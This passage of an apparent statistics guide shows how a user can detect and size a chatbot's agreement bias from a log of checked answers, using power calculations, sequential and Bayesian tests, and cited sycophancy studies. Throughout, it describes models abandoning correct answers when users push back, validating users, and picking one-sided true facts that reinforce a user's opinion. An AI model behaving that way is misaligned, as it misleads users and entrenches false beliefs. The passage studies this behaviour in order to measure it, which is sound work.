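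Large benchmarks can also have too few cases of one kind. In *Hearing is Believing?*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) tested audio models on sets that included a spoken version of GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic problems. GPT-4o-Mini-Audio-Preview, an older OpenAI model, first answered 1,235 of the problems correctly and 75 wrongly. When the user then firmly rejected its answer, the model abandoned 2.2% of the correct answers (95% interval 1.5% to 3.2%) and corrected 26.7% of the wrong ones (18% to 38%). The second interval is about twelve times as wide, so one of the two rates remained rather uncertain even with 1,310 problems. If the rates were equal, the smaller group's interval would be about four times as wide. The rest of the difference arises because estimates of rates near zero vary less. Yao and colleagues divided the problems by whether the model's first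 answer was right, not by whether the user's view was, so these groups are not the two rows of a log, but the same arithmetic applies.

### How large a bias to expect

The number of answers a user should plan for depends on the bias they expect, and published rates of sycophancy vary widely. Most were measured on questions that researchers chose because they invite sycophancy or make it easy to score. Even for the same model, such a rate can be higher or lower than s in an ordinary log.

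One of the comparisons closest to a log comes from Shapira and colleagues, who found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. The suggestion always contradicted the answer the model had given on its own. If a chatbot copied at a constant rate, the share of these suggestions it adopted would be s. But on half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the user suggested the correct one. In the worked example, the chatbot's own answer is wrong on only 15% of questions.

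This matters if models adopt suggestions more readily when their own answer is wrong. Opus 5's average of 21% could then mean, at one extreme, that it adopted 42% of the correct suggestions and none of the wrong ones. With 85% own accuracy, its s would be 0.15 × 42%, or about 6%. At the other extreme, it adopted correct and wrong suggestions equally often, and s would be 21%. The same reasoning puts Sonnet 5's s between 63% and 78%. A user as accurate as the one in the worked example would need between 122 and 1,389 checked answers to detect Opus 5's bias, but perhaps two or three dozen to detect Sonnet 5's.

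These ranges apply to difficult exam questions, which Shapira and colleagues took from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, and to unusually plausible wrong suggestions. The rate might be lower for a user whose mistakes are less plausible, or higher for one who asks about subjects the chatbot has little information about.

Guo and colleagues found switching rates of 14% and 30% for GPT-5.4 on business questions, and Botas and colleagues found Pander Scores from roughly zero to 28. These results suggest a similarly wide range. But Guo and colleagues made their suggestion after the model had answered, whereas a user counts only first replies in a log. A Pander Score measures expressed support, which can change without the answer switching from no to yes, so a score of 20 doesn't imply an s of 20%.

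A chatbot's rate also varies with how the user asks. *SyPS* tested nine open-weight models, none of them at the frontier, on social situations and opinions written in eight versions that differed only in the user's manner. Seeking reassurance or expressing distress often made the models more sycophantic, while an instruction to judge independently tended to make them less so. Someone who usually writes "I'm worried that I've got this wrong" may therefore find a different s from someone who writes "I'm certain".

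A bias of 20% is reasonable for planning, but it is not an estimate for any particular chatbot. If the true bias is nearer 5%, most users will never detect it from their personal logs.

### Differences between the app and the API

Researchers usually access a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets a program send it questions directly. Most users type into an app or website, where the company may add instructions, safety filters and memory. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) cite a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies mainly used APIs. They also compared API access with app or website access for ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

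Klem and Peters took their questions from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. For three of the measures, they used 1,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored whether each reply validated the user, softened its criticism or accepted the user's account without challenging it. For the fourth measure, moral sycophancy, they used 1,000 conflicts in which the forum had sided with the poster, and paired each post with a version told by the other party. They counted a model as sycophantic if it told both parties they had done nothing wrong. They sent each prompt once through the API at its default settings and three times through the app, in a fresh chat each time.

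| Model | All four measures, API | All four measures, app | Sided with both parties, API | Sided with both parties, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the app. DeepSeek was less so overall, because it sided with both parties about half as often there as through the API. Anyone adjusting a published API figure for the app would therefore be guessing, even about whether to raise or lower it. The experiment also can't show which feature of the apps made the difference. The results are for particular versions from April and May 2026. During data collection, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default model, so the researchers had to select the old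 one explicitly.

None of these percentages is s. The posts for the first three measures come only from users whom the forum had judged to be at fault, so they have no equivalent of A_R. The results also depend on the scorer. Two people who checked 100 replies found that the model had accepted the user's account in 31% and 36% of them, while GPT-4o's scoring gave 53%. Klem and Peters also note that supportive or indirect replies are sometimes appropriate.

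Moral sycophancy comes closer to s, because the forum judged one party right and the other wrong in each conflict. If the forum's verdict counts as the outcome, A_R + A_W − 1 equals the share of conflicts in which the model sides with both parties minus the share in which it sides with neither. Klem and Peters count only the conflicts in which it sides with both, so their rate is at least as high as s and may be considerably higher. The conflicts are also moral disputes judged by one online community, while the questions in a log have factual outcomes.

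Agreement bias may also depend on whether the user types or speaks. Yao and colleagues gave three audio-capable models or model families, now dated, the same arithmetic and moral questions as text and as speech. On average, the models abandoned 14% of their correct answers when the question and the user's challenge were both text, and 42% when both were spoken. Most of these challenges came after the model had answered, so the figures can't be converted into s, but they are a reason to log voice chats separately.

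Before collecting their data, Klem and Peters calculated how many observations they would need to tell a rate of 50% from one of 57%. For 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, they needed 796 per condition, or 1,592 in total. They treated this number as approximate because the calculation assumes independent observations, and their design used the same prompts in both conditions. Small differences take many observations to detect when rates are near 50%, because observed rates vary most there.

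A user who wants to compare the biases of two chatbots needs even more checked answers, because each estimate of s already combines two uncertain rates. To tell a bias of 20% from one of 10% in the worked example, the user would need about 1,289 checked answers from each chatbot. A user might be able to detect one chatbot's bias from a personal log, but will seldom have enough answers to tell whether another chatbot is less biased.

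### Small logs

The formulas above use a normal approximation, which assumes that the possible estimates follow a bell curve. This approximation is poor with 22 checked answers. A log of that size contains about 15 right views and 7 wrong ones on average, so one more agreement with a wrong view raises the estimate by 14 points. There is a 7% chance that the log contains three or fewer wrong views. If the bias is 50%, there is a 31% chance that the chatbot agrees with all 15 right views. The usual formula would then give A_R a standard error of zero.

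Fisher's exact test compares two groups by counting the possible arrangements of the results instead of relying on a curve. When the test is applied to the chatbot's accuracy on 15 right and 7 wrong views, its exact power to detect a bias of 50% is 61%, while the formula gives 80%. With 21 right views and 9 wrong ones, the exact power is 83%. For a bias this large, 30 checked answers are therefore a safer target than 22.

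Intervals have the same weakness. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations with known success rates and counted how often different intervals contained the true rate. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal approximation for large samples. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the observed data, were also too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues give no sample size at which the normal approximation becomes safe, because this depends on the case.

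For a single agreement rate, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. With an observed rate p, n cases and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If the chatbot agreed with none of 20 wrong views, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%, so it still includes the 15% expected of the unbiased chatbot in the worked example. The Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0% to 17%. It is exact in the sense that it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary.

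For s, the user has to combine two rates. A method by Newcombe, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as better than the normal interval but harder to apply, starts with a Wilson interval for each rate. If these run from L_R to U_R and from L_W to U_W, the limits for s are

lower limit: s − √[(A_R − L_R)² + (A_W − L_W)²]

upper limit: s + √[(U_R − A_R)² + (U_W − A_W)²]

The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues prefer is easier with a computer. Suppose the user starts by regarding every value of A_R and A_W as equally likely. After 14 agreements with 15 right views and 4 with 7 wrong ones, the plausible values of A_R follow a Beta(15, 2) distribution and those of A_W a Beta(5, 4) distribution. The user draws a few thousand random values from each, adds each pair and subtracts 1. The middle 95% of the results is the interval for s. All three methods can be compared on this log:

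| Method | Estimate of s | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 50% | 12% to 89% |
| Newcombe | 50% | 11% to 78% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely at first | 44% | 8% to 76% |

The Bayesian estimate is lower because the starting assumption centres s on zero, and 22 answers are too few to outweigh it completely. The share of draws above zero also gives the probability of a bias, which the other methods don't provide. Here it is about 99%. That probability depends on the starting assumption, so a user who changed the assumption after seeing the results could reach almost any conclusion from the same log.

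Bowyer and colleagues' main test somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumed. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the method still generally did at least as well as the normal approximation. Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, but for evaluations with many questions. A user can reasonably choose the size of a log with the normal formulas and then analyse the results with one of the other intervals.

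### Related questions

Someone with a broken boiler may ask a chatbot five related questions, such as whether the warranty has lapsed, whether it covers the pump and whether a local engineer can do the repair. If the chatbot has misunderstood the warranty, it may get all five wrong. Those five log entries then provide less information than entries for five unrelated questions would.

If each topic has m questions and the results within a topic have a correlation of ρ, the required number of checked answers grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five questions per topic and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so 134 checked answers become about 241. With a correlation of 1, the five answers on a topic would give no more information than one, and the user would need 670.

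Answers to related questions can be strongly correlated, which increases the number of questions needed. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which account for this correlation. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. The required sample grows with the square of this ratio, so DROP's 9,622 questions were only as informative as about 1,000 unrelated ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models understate standard errors by 40 to 60%. Correcting an error of that size would multiply the required sample by about 3 to 6.

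The factor of 1.8 is too pessimistic for some logs. If the user is right on some questions about a topic and wrong on others, how well the chatbot knows that topic affects its accuracy in both rows. Part of this effect cancels out in s, the difference between the two accuracies. It doesn't cancel if the chatbot copies the user more on some topics than on others.

To allow for related questions, the user can add a topic to each entry and resample whole topics instead of single answers, as *A Calibrated Instrument* and *SyPS* did with versions of the same question. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates clustered standard errors and power. However, these corrections need a fair number of topics. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered samples, clustered standard errors still gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that included the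 clusters had the right coverage at every size. For a short log, it is simpler to choose one question per topic before seeing the chatbot's answers and leave the others out of the calculation.

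## Updating the estimate after each outcome

The sample sizes above are for a user who waits for a planned number of checked answers and then calculates once. Someone who already suspects their chatbot of agreement bias is more likely to check the log after each outcome and stop when it seems to show bias. This produces too many false alarms unless the test allows for repeated checks.

### Why repeated looking misleads

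A false alarm rate of 5% applies only if the user checks the record once. An unbiased chatbot's record drifts by chance, and a user who checks it after every outcome is likely to see it when it looks most biased. Even when the bias is real, an estimate made then will usually be too high.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published the classic figures on repeated testing in 1969. In one of their cases, which resembles a log of yes-or-no outcomes, a fair coin is tested for bias at the 5% level after every toss. *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014), a post on the blog Statistics in Seattle, reproduced their table with 10,000 simulations per setting. About 17% of the fair coins had failed at least one test by the 50th toss, 23% by the 100th and 26% by the 150th.

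*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives higher false-alarm rates for continuous measurements: 14% after 5 looks, 19% after 10 and 37% after 100. With no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm becomes certain. The coin figures are lower partly because the earliest tests can't produce a false alarm. Even five identical tosses have a probability of 6%, which is above the 5% threshold.

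A user who planned for 134 checked answers but tested after each one would have a false alarm rate of about 25%. In about half of these false alarms, the chatbot would appear to contradict the user too often, so someone who stops only for apparent sycophancy would have about half as many false alarms.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and make each test stricter. According to Pocock, keeping the overall false-positive rate at 5% requires a significance level of 1.58% per look for five looks, 1.06% for ten and 0.75% for twenty. In his example, a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma was analysed five times, and the last p-value was below 5% but not below 1.58%, so he calls the difference interesting but inconclusive. A user who checks the log once a month for ten months could apply the 1.06% level by waiting for an estimate about 2.6 standard errors from zero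 instead of 1.96. This works only if the user keeps to the ten looks.

### Wald's ratio test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets the user evaluate the evidence after every outcome. It compares two specific explanations of the log by keeping a running score of how much better one fits than the other. The worked example compares a chatbot with a bias of 20% to one with no bias, both with an own accuracy of 85%. The score starts at 1, and after each checked answer the user multiplies it by the probability of that result if the chatbot is biased, divided by the probability if it is not.

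| Result | Probability with 20% bias | Probability with no bias | Multiply the score by |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wrong, chatbot agrees | 32% | 15% | 2.13 |
| User wrong, chatbot disagrees | 68% | 85% | 0.80 |
| User right, chatbot agrees | 88% | 85% | 1.04 |
| User right, chatbot disagrees | 12% | 15% | 0.80 |

A score of 20 means that the log is 20 times as probable if the chatbot is biased as if it is not. Four false agreements in a row would be enough to reach it. If the chatbot is unbiased, the score averages 1 after any number of answers, because occasional large increases offset frequent small decreases. An unbiased chatbot therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20, however often the user checks it.

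To find out how long this takes, it helps to add logarithms instead of multiplying. The natural logarithm of the score measures evidence in units called nats, and a score of 20 is about 3.0 nats. If the bias is real, a case in which the user was wrong adds on average

0.32 × ln(0.32/0.15) + 0.68 × ln(0.68/0.85) = 0.091 nats

and a case in which the user was right adds

0.88 × ln(0.88/0.85) + 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.15) = 0.004 nats

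If 30% of the user's views are wrong, each checked answer adds an average of 0.030 nats of evidence, so reaching 3.0 nats (a score of 20) takes about 100 answers. The true figure is nearer 110 because the final answer usually overshoots 20. Roughly half of individual logs would reach 20 within about 80 answers, but about one in eight would need more than 200. The 30% of answers where the user was wrong supply about 91% of the evidence.

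With only an upper threshold, a user whose chatbot is unbiased might never stop collecting answers, so Wald's full test also has a lower threshold. For a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the user reports a bias if the score reaches 16 and reports no bias if it falls to 0.21. By Wald's approximation, the test takes an average of about 64 answers if the bias is 20% and 52 if there is none. A fixed-size test that has the same error rates, also takes q as known and also looks for bias in only one direction would need about 104 answers.

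Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average when one of the two explanations is true. *Sequential analysis*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, reports a reduction in observations of about half for error rates of 3% or less, which is close to the reduction here.

But the true bias may lie between the two values. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that medical trials may have rarely adopted the test because it might never end in such a case. In the worked example, a wrong result is a bigger problem than delay. If the bias were 10%, the test would still end after about 75 answers on average, but the result would be a bias of 20% in about 40% of logs and no bias in the rest.

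### When the chatbot's own accuracy is unknown

The table of multipliers assumes that q is 85%, and the score can be misleading if that assumption is wrong. If an unbiased chatbot's own accuracy is only 75%, it will agree with a quarter of the user's wrong views, and each of these agreements will more than double the score. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 then rises from at most 5% to about 25%.

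A fairer comparison is with the unbiased chatbot that best fits the log. In the worked example, that chatbot is 82% accurate, the same as the biased chatbot overall. A wrong view now adds 0.057 nats instead of 0.091, and a right view adds 0.013 instead of 0.004. Right views become more useful because they help rule out the explanation that the chatbot is inaccurate rather than biased. Reaching a score of 20 takes about 113 answers on average, but only if the user already knows the biased chatbot's two agreement rates.

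*Universal Inference* (2019) describes a test that doesn't require this knowledge and remains valid whenever the user stops. Applied to a log, it has three steps:

1. Before each new outcome, estimate both agreement rates from the earlier entries, and record the probability they give to the result that follows. Adding half an agreement and half a disagreement to each row avoids probabilities of zero.
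2. Multiply these probabilities together.
3. Divide by the highest probability that any single unbiased accuracy could give to the whole log.

If the result reaches 20, the user can reject the hypothesis that the chatbot is unbiased, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%. Because the early predictions are poor, the user needs more answers to get there. In the worked example, a rough calculation gives an average of 300 answers, about three times as many as when q is known.

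### Intervals that stay valid

A ratio test shows whether there is a bias, but the user may also want to know how large it is. The guarantee of an ordinary 95% interval, like that of an ordinary test, holds only for a sample size chosen before seeing any data. A confidence sequence gives an interval after each observation, and with 95% probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true value. The user can therefore stop at any point without extra false alarms, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains.

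Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a formula simple enough for a spreadsheet. For a rate observed in n yes-or-no cases, the interval extends either side of the observed rate by

0.85 × √[(ln ln 2n + 0.72 × ln(10.4/α))/n]

where α is the permitted chance of error. To get an interval for s, the user can set α to 2.5% for each agreement rate and add the two margins. After 337 checked answers, which would measure s to within 10 points in a single planned calculation, this gives a margin of 34 points. The simple formula is wasteful because it assumes the most variable rate possible, 50%. Howard and colleagues recommend it only where simplicity is vital, and report that their better versions less than double the width of an ordinary interval. Still, an interval twice as wide needs four times as many answers to make up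 the difference, or about 1,350 here.

*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) makes a simple change to the usual interval so that it is valid each time the user checks it. The new interval is also a large-sample approximation, so it is a poor choice for the first few dozen answers. A user who mainly wants to know whether there is a bias will get an answer sooner from a ratio test.

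### Starting with a prior

The user can estimate s and q together with Bayes' rule. They start with a prior probability for each combination of s and q and multiply it by the probability of the log under that combination. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the updated probabilities. Summing these over q gives the probability of each value of s.

Suppose that the log has 50 checked answers. The user was right in 35, with 31 agreements, and wrong in 15, with 5 agreements. The probability of this log is proportional to

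A_R³¹ × (1 − A_R)⁴ × A_W⁵ × (1 − A_W)¹⁰

This simplified example allows only three values for bias (0%, 20% and 40%) and three for own accuracy (75%, 85% and 95%). The accuracies have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, respectively. The table compares a sceptical user, who thinks bias is unlikely, with a suspicious user, who expects it. It also shows what each would conclude from a log four times as long with the same agreement rates.

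| User | Checked answers | No bias | 20% bias | 40% bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Sceptical | 50 | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| Sceptical | 200 | 0.5% | 98% | 1% |
| Suspicious | 0 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Suspicious | 50 | 6% | 65% | 29% |
| Suspicious | 200 | under 0.1% | 97% | 3% |

After 50 answers, the two users still disagree about whether a worrying bias is likely, so the prior matters as much as the log. After 200 answers, they agree. A finer grid would spread the probability over biases near 20%, so these percentages overstate how precisely the users can estimate s, even after 200 answers.

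The updated probabilities do not depend on why the user stopped, so this method is convenient for someone who checks the results often. False alarms are still possible, though. Suppose both users stop as soon as they are 95% sure of a bias. If the chatbot is unbiased, the sceptical user has at most a 1.3% chance of ever reaching that point, and the suspicious user has at most a 21% chance. These limits assume that the prior for q is a fair description of the chatbots the user might have.

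A published rate is a fair prior only if researchers measured something close to s, on the same model version and in the same app the user has. *When Truth Is Overridden* found that a simple statement of opinion led to agreement with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, but a false agreement rate alone does not determine s. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* is a better basis because its benchmark includes users with correct beliefs. It also tracks uncertain replies separately and splits its results by which answer was true, which makes a preference for one answer easier to spot.

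If the match is poor, the prior should be wide. A suspicion that came from the logged false agreements should not shape the prior, because that would count them twice. It is useful to run the calculation with both a sceptical and a suspicious prior. If the conclusions differ, the log is too short.

### Inferring sycophancy without outcomes

A user who pays attention to how a chatbot agrees might hope to detect sycophancy without waiting for outcomes. Chandra and colleagues simulated an ideal version of this user, who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. The question is whether some claim is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and the user starts out undecided. Each round of conversation has four steps:

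1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side with the probability she currently gives it.
2. The bot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whichever claim would most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, even if the claim is false.
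4. The user updates her belief.

Chandra and colleagues varied π, the probability of a sycophantic reply, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value. They counted the conversations in which the user ever became at least 99% confident of the false answer, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

The impartial bot is the baseline. Each of its reports multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, so an undecided user becomes 99% sure of something false only after receiving 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones. By the same reasoning as in Wald's test, this happens in less than 1% of conversations.

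For a naive user, who assumes that the bot is impartial, false certainty became more common as π increased. It was significantly above the baseline even at a π of 0.1 and reached 50% when every reply was sycophantic. To test whether false claims alone were responsible, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made up claims at random. This bot also misled the user, but less often than the sycophantic bot at every π above zero, because random claims do not follow the user's opinion and so do not reinforce it.

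The informed user knows that the bot may be sycophantic and starts by treating every value of π as equally likely. After each reply, she updates her beliefs about both the question and π. On average she learns how sycophantic the bot is, because its replies support whatever she has just said more often than the facts would. She became falsely certain much less often than the naive user, but still significantly more often than the baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. The risk declined from 0.6 upwards, because such frequent agreement is easy to notice and she stops trusting the bot. Moderate sycophancy is more dangerous to her because the bot still seems informative.

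Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that never lies but, when it is being sycophantic, picks whichever of its two true facts better supports the user. With a naive user, this bot caused less false certainty than the lying bot, but still more than the baseline when π was 0.1 or higher. It misled the informed user more than the lying bot did, and this effect was significant when π was 0.2 or higher. They suggest that selecting true facts leaves weaker statistical traces than inventing false ones.

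These results depend on simplified settings, such as a fixed π and facts of equal strength. Chandra and colleagues report that other settings change the overall rates but not the pattern. The worked example's 20% can't be read directly off their curves, because a sycophantic reply in the simulation does more than repeat the user's opinion.

A log without outcomes also provides weaker evidence of bias. If the user knew that they were right 70% of the time and the chatbot 85%, they would expect agreement on 64% of questions without bias and 71% with a bias of 20%. This difference provides 0.012 nats of evidence per answer, so reaching a score of 20 would take about 257 answers instead of 100. But the user can't confirm either accuracy without outcomes, and a better-informed user would see more agreement even without bias.

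### Treating agreement as independent evidence

Many users don't try to estimate the chatbot's sycophancy and take its agreement as a second opinion. In the worked example, a user who is 70% sure and believes the chatbot is unbiased should become 93% sure when it agrees. A user who allows for the bias should become 87% sure. If the chatbot always agreed, its agreement would carry no information, and the user should stay at 70%.

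Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a related result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, a user states a hypothesis, and the chatbot replies with an example that would be typical if the hypothesis were true. The user treats the example as new evidence about the world. Averaged over the hypotheses a user might state, these examples exactly match what the user already expected to see, so the average belief does not move towards the truth. But each user keeps receiving examples that fit their own hypothesis and grows more confident in it.

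They tested this with 557 people and a version of a classic puzzle in which participants see 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. The rule was any three even numbers, though most people think of something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, participants stated their hypothesis and their confidence in it, and GPT-5.1-Chat showed them further sequences. The chatbot had different instructions for each of five groups of participants.

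| Sequences or instructions | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Told to be agreeable | 11.8% | Not given |
| Chosen to fit the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the chatbot without special instructions became more confident, although hardly any of them found the rule. Their results were statistically equivalent to those of people whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their hypothesis. People who saw random sequences did much better, because those sequences often satisfied the rule but didn't fit their hypothesis.

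The evidence is stronger on confidence than on discovery. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences was not statistically significant, and the comparison between the default chatbot and random sequences was exploratory. People in the random group were more likely to leave before giving a final rating, so 16.1% of ratings were missing there, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. The puzzle had low stakes, and a real belief may be harder to shift in either direction.

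The confirming sequences all satisfied the true rule, so the chatbot showed those participants nothing false. Selective evidence misled them, as it did the informed user in the simulations with a truthful bot.

### What verified outcomes would change

In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, the user never learns the answer to her question. If she did, her false certainty would end at once, whatever the value of π. Learning the outcome after she had acted on the belief would not undo the action, but she could still learn about the bot by looking back over its replies to see which of her wrong opinions it had supported.

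Outcomes from earlier questions could also protect the informed user on later ones. She starts each conversation knowing nothing about π. A log of checked answers could let her start with a much narrower range, which should reduce the excess of false certainty at moderate values of π. The simulations do not test this, so they can't show how many outcomes she would need. Even if she knew π exactly, she would not be safe, because she still could not tell which individual replies were sycophantic.

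A chatbot can mislead a user with facts that are true but one-sided. A user who looks up each fact will find that it is correct and may trust the chatbot more. Only the outcome of the question itself can show that the selection was misleading, so the log should record the chatbot's conclusion as well as its supporting claims. If the chatbot lists one-sided facts but draws no conclusion, the outcome cannot contradict it, and s will not reflect the problem.

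*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) extends the work of Chandra and colleagues with a model in which belief changes continuously. The strength of the feedback is the bot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's taste for flattery. Above a critical strength, a slight initial leaning can settle into a stable false conviction. Genuine outside information can reverse it, but only if it is strong enough to overcome the feedback. The reversal is expected because the equations assume that this information pushes towards the truth. The model's contribution is the finding that weak evidence may leave an entrenched belief almost unchanged. As in the simulations, a bot that selects facts to suit the user is harder to counter.

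In both models, the simulated user knows exactly how often a true fact points the wrong way, which is like knowing the rate of ordinary error, q, in advance. A real user has to estimate q from the same outcomes as s, which in the worked example raised the average number of checked answers needed from about 100 to about 300. The models also leave out real people who misremember what they believed or stop checking once they feel sure.

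## Outcomes that come late, seldom or only for some answers

Even a user who never stops checking needs time to collect 134 checked answers. The wait depends on how often they ask questions, what share of them ever get an outcome and how soon the outcomes arrive. If outcomes arrive more often for some answers than for others, waiting longer only makes the estimate of s more precise around the wrong value.

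### From checked answers to weeks

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 38 students at American colleges to use a study chatbot for two weeks for any text query they would normally send to a chatbot. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, or 45 a week. These included essay editing, programming help, film recommendations and small talk, and each follow-up message counted separately, so most of the queries would not belong in a log.

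The study doesn't report how many queries stated a view that an outcome could confirm or refute, so this calculation assumes that 10% of queries state a view on a checkable question and that the user eventually learns the outcome for 30% of these. The log then gains 1.35 checked answers a week (45 × 0.10 × 0.30), and collecting 134 takes about 99 weeks. The user's view would turn out to be wrong in about one checked answer every two and a half weeks. Even if both assumptions are right, chance could make the wait about 17 weeks shorter or longer.

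Differences between users matter much more. The least active student sent 14 queries in the two weeks and the most active sent 277. Under the same assumptions, the least active student would need more than 12 years and the most active about 32 weeks. Jain and colleagues recruited only people who had used chatbots for at least 15 minutes a day on at least four days in the previous week. But in a February 2026 survey of American adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 31% of chatbot users used one less often than several times a week, while 33% used one several times a day or more. Someone who sends ten queries a week would need more than eight years.

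Research on how often people check answers doesn't settle the 30% figure. In a survey described in National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, 17.4% of AI users said they always verify what AI tells them, and about 12% said they rarely or never do. These are shares of people, not of answers, and people may overstate how careful they are. Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January and found that users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when Claude had produced something like a document or a program. But the analysis covered only what people typed in the chat, so it missed anyone who checked with a search engine or waited to see what happened.

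The wait is therefore very uncertain. If 20% of queries stated a checkable view and the user learned half of the outcomes, collecting 134 checked answers would take about 30 weeks. If those shares were 5% and 15%, it would take more than seven years. A user can replace both assumed shares with their own figures after a month or two of logging.

### Rare outcomes and late outcomes

If the user learns 15% of outcomes instead of 30%, the time needed to collect 134 checked answers roughly doubles, from 99 weeks to 199. A delay usually adds less time, because the user can keep logging new questions while waiting for old outcomes. Suppose outcomes arrive an average of 26 weeks after the question. Few arrive in the first few months, but the weekly number then rises to 1.35. The delay adds roughly 26 weeks to the total, so the user has 134 checked answers after about 125 weeks.

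To calculate how many outcomes will have arrived by week T, let λ be the number of questions logged each week that will eventually have a known outcome, here 1.35. Let F(t) be the share of those outcomes that arrive within t weeks of the question. A question that the user asked t weeks ago counts with probability F(t), and adding these probabilities over the life of the log gives

N(T) = λ × ∫₀ᵀ F(t) dt

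If an outstanding outcome is equally likely to arrive in any week, however long the user has already waited, the delays follow an exponential distribution. With a mean delay of m weeks, the formula becomes

N(T) = λ × [T − m(1 − e^(−T/m))]

If outcomes arrive after a mean delay of 26 weeks, the user has about 13 after half a year, compared with 35 if they arrived immediately. After a year, the user has about 40 instead of 70. The gap then levels off at about 35, which is the number of answers still waiting for an outcome at any time.

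| Aim | Checked answers | Weeks, immediate outcomes | Weeks, mean delay of 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a bias of 50% | 30 | 22 | 43 |
| Detect a bias of 20% | 134 | 99 | 125 |
| Measure a bias of 20% to within 10 points | 337 | 250 | 276 |
| Detect a bias of 10% | 513 | 380 | 406 |

A half-year delay nearly doubles the time it takes to detect a very large bias but makes little difference to the longest logs. Those logs are impractical anyway, since 380 weeks is more than seven years and the company will probably have replaced the model long before then.

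When some delays are very long, late outcomes can't be treated separately from rare ones. A user who keeps a log for two years should count a question that takes ten years to settle among the 70% that never settle.

### Why the first outcomes can be unrepresentative

After six months, most of the outcomes in a log come from questions that settle quickly. Researchers who test how well language models predict events have a similar problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal test as asking about future events and waiting for the outcomes, but this can take months or years. Researchers therefore often use past questions that already have answers, which can make the sample unrepresentative.

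One example from Paleka and colleagues is a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a sample of questions settled by 2025 could include this one only if the answer was "no". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another had settled early in this way.

A personal log can contain many such questions. If a user writes, "I think my boiler will last until 2030", only a breakdown can settle the question before 2030. Someone who often makes predictions like this will learn about their mistakes first and have their correct predictions confirmed years later. In the meantime, A_W would come largely from long-range predictions that failed early, and A_R from unrelated questions that were settled quickly. The formula for s assumes that the chatbot is equally accurate on both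 groups, and there is little reason to expect that here.

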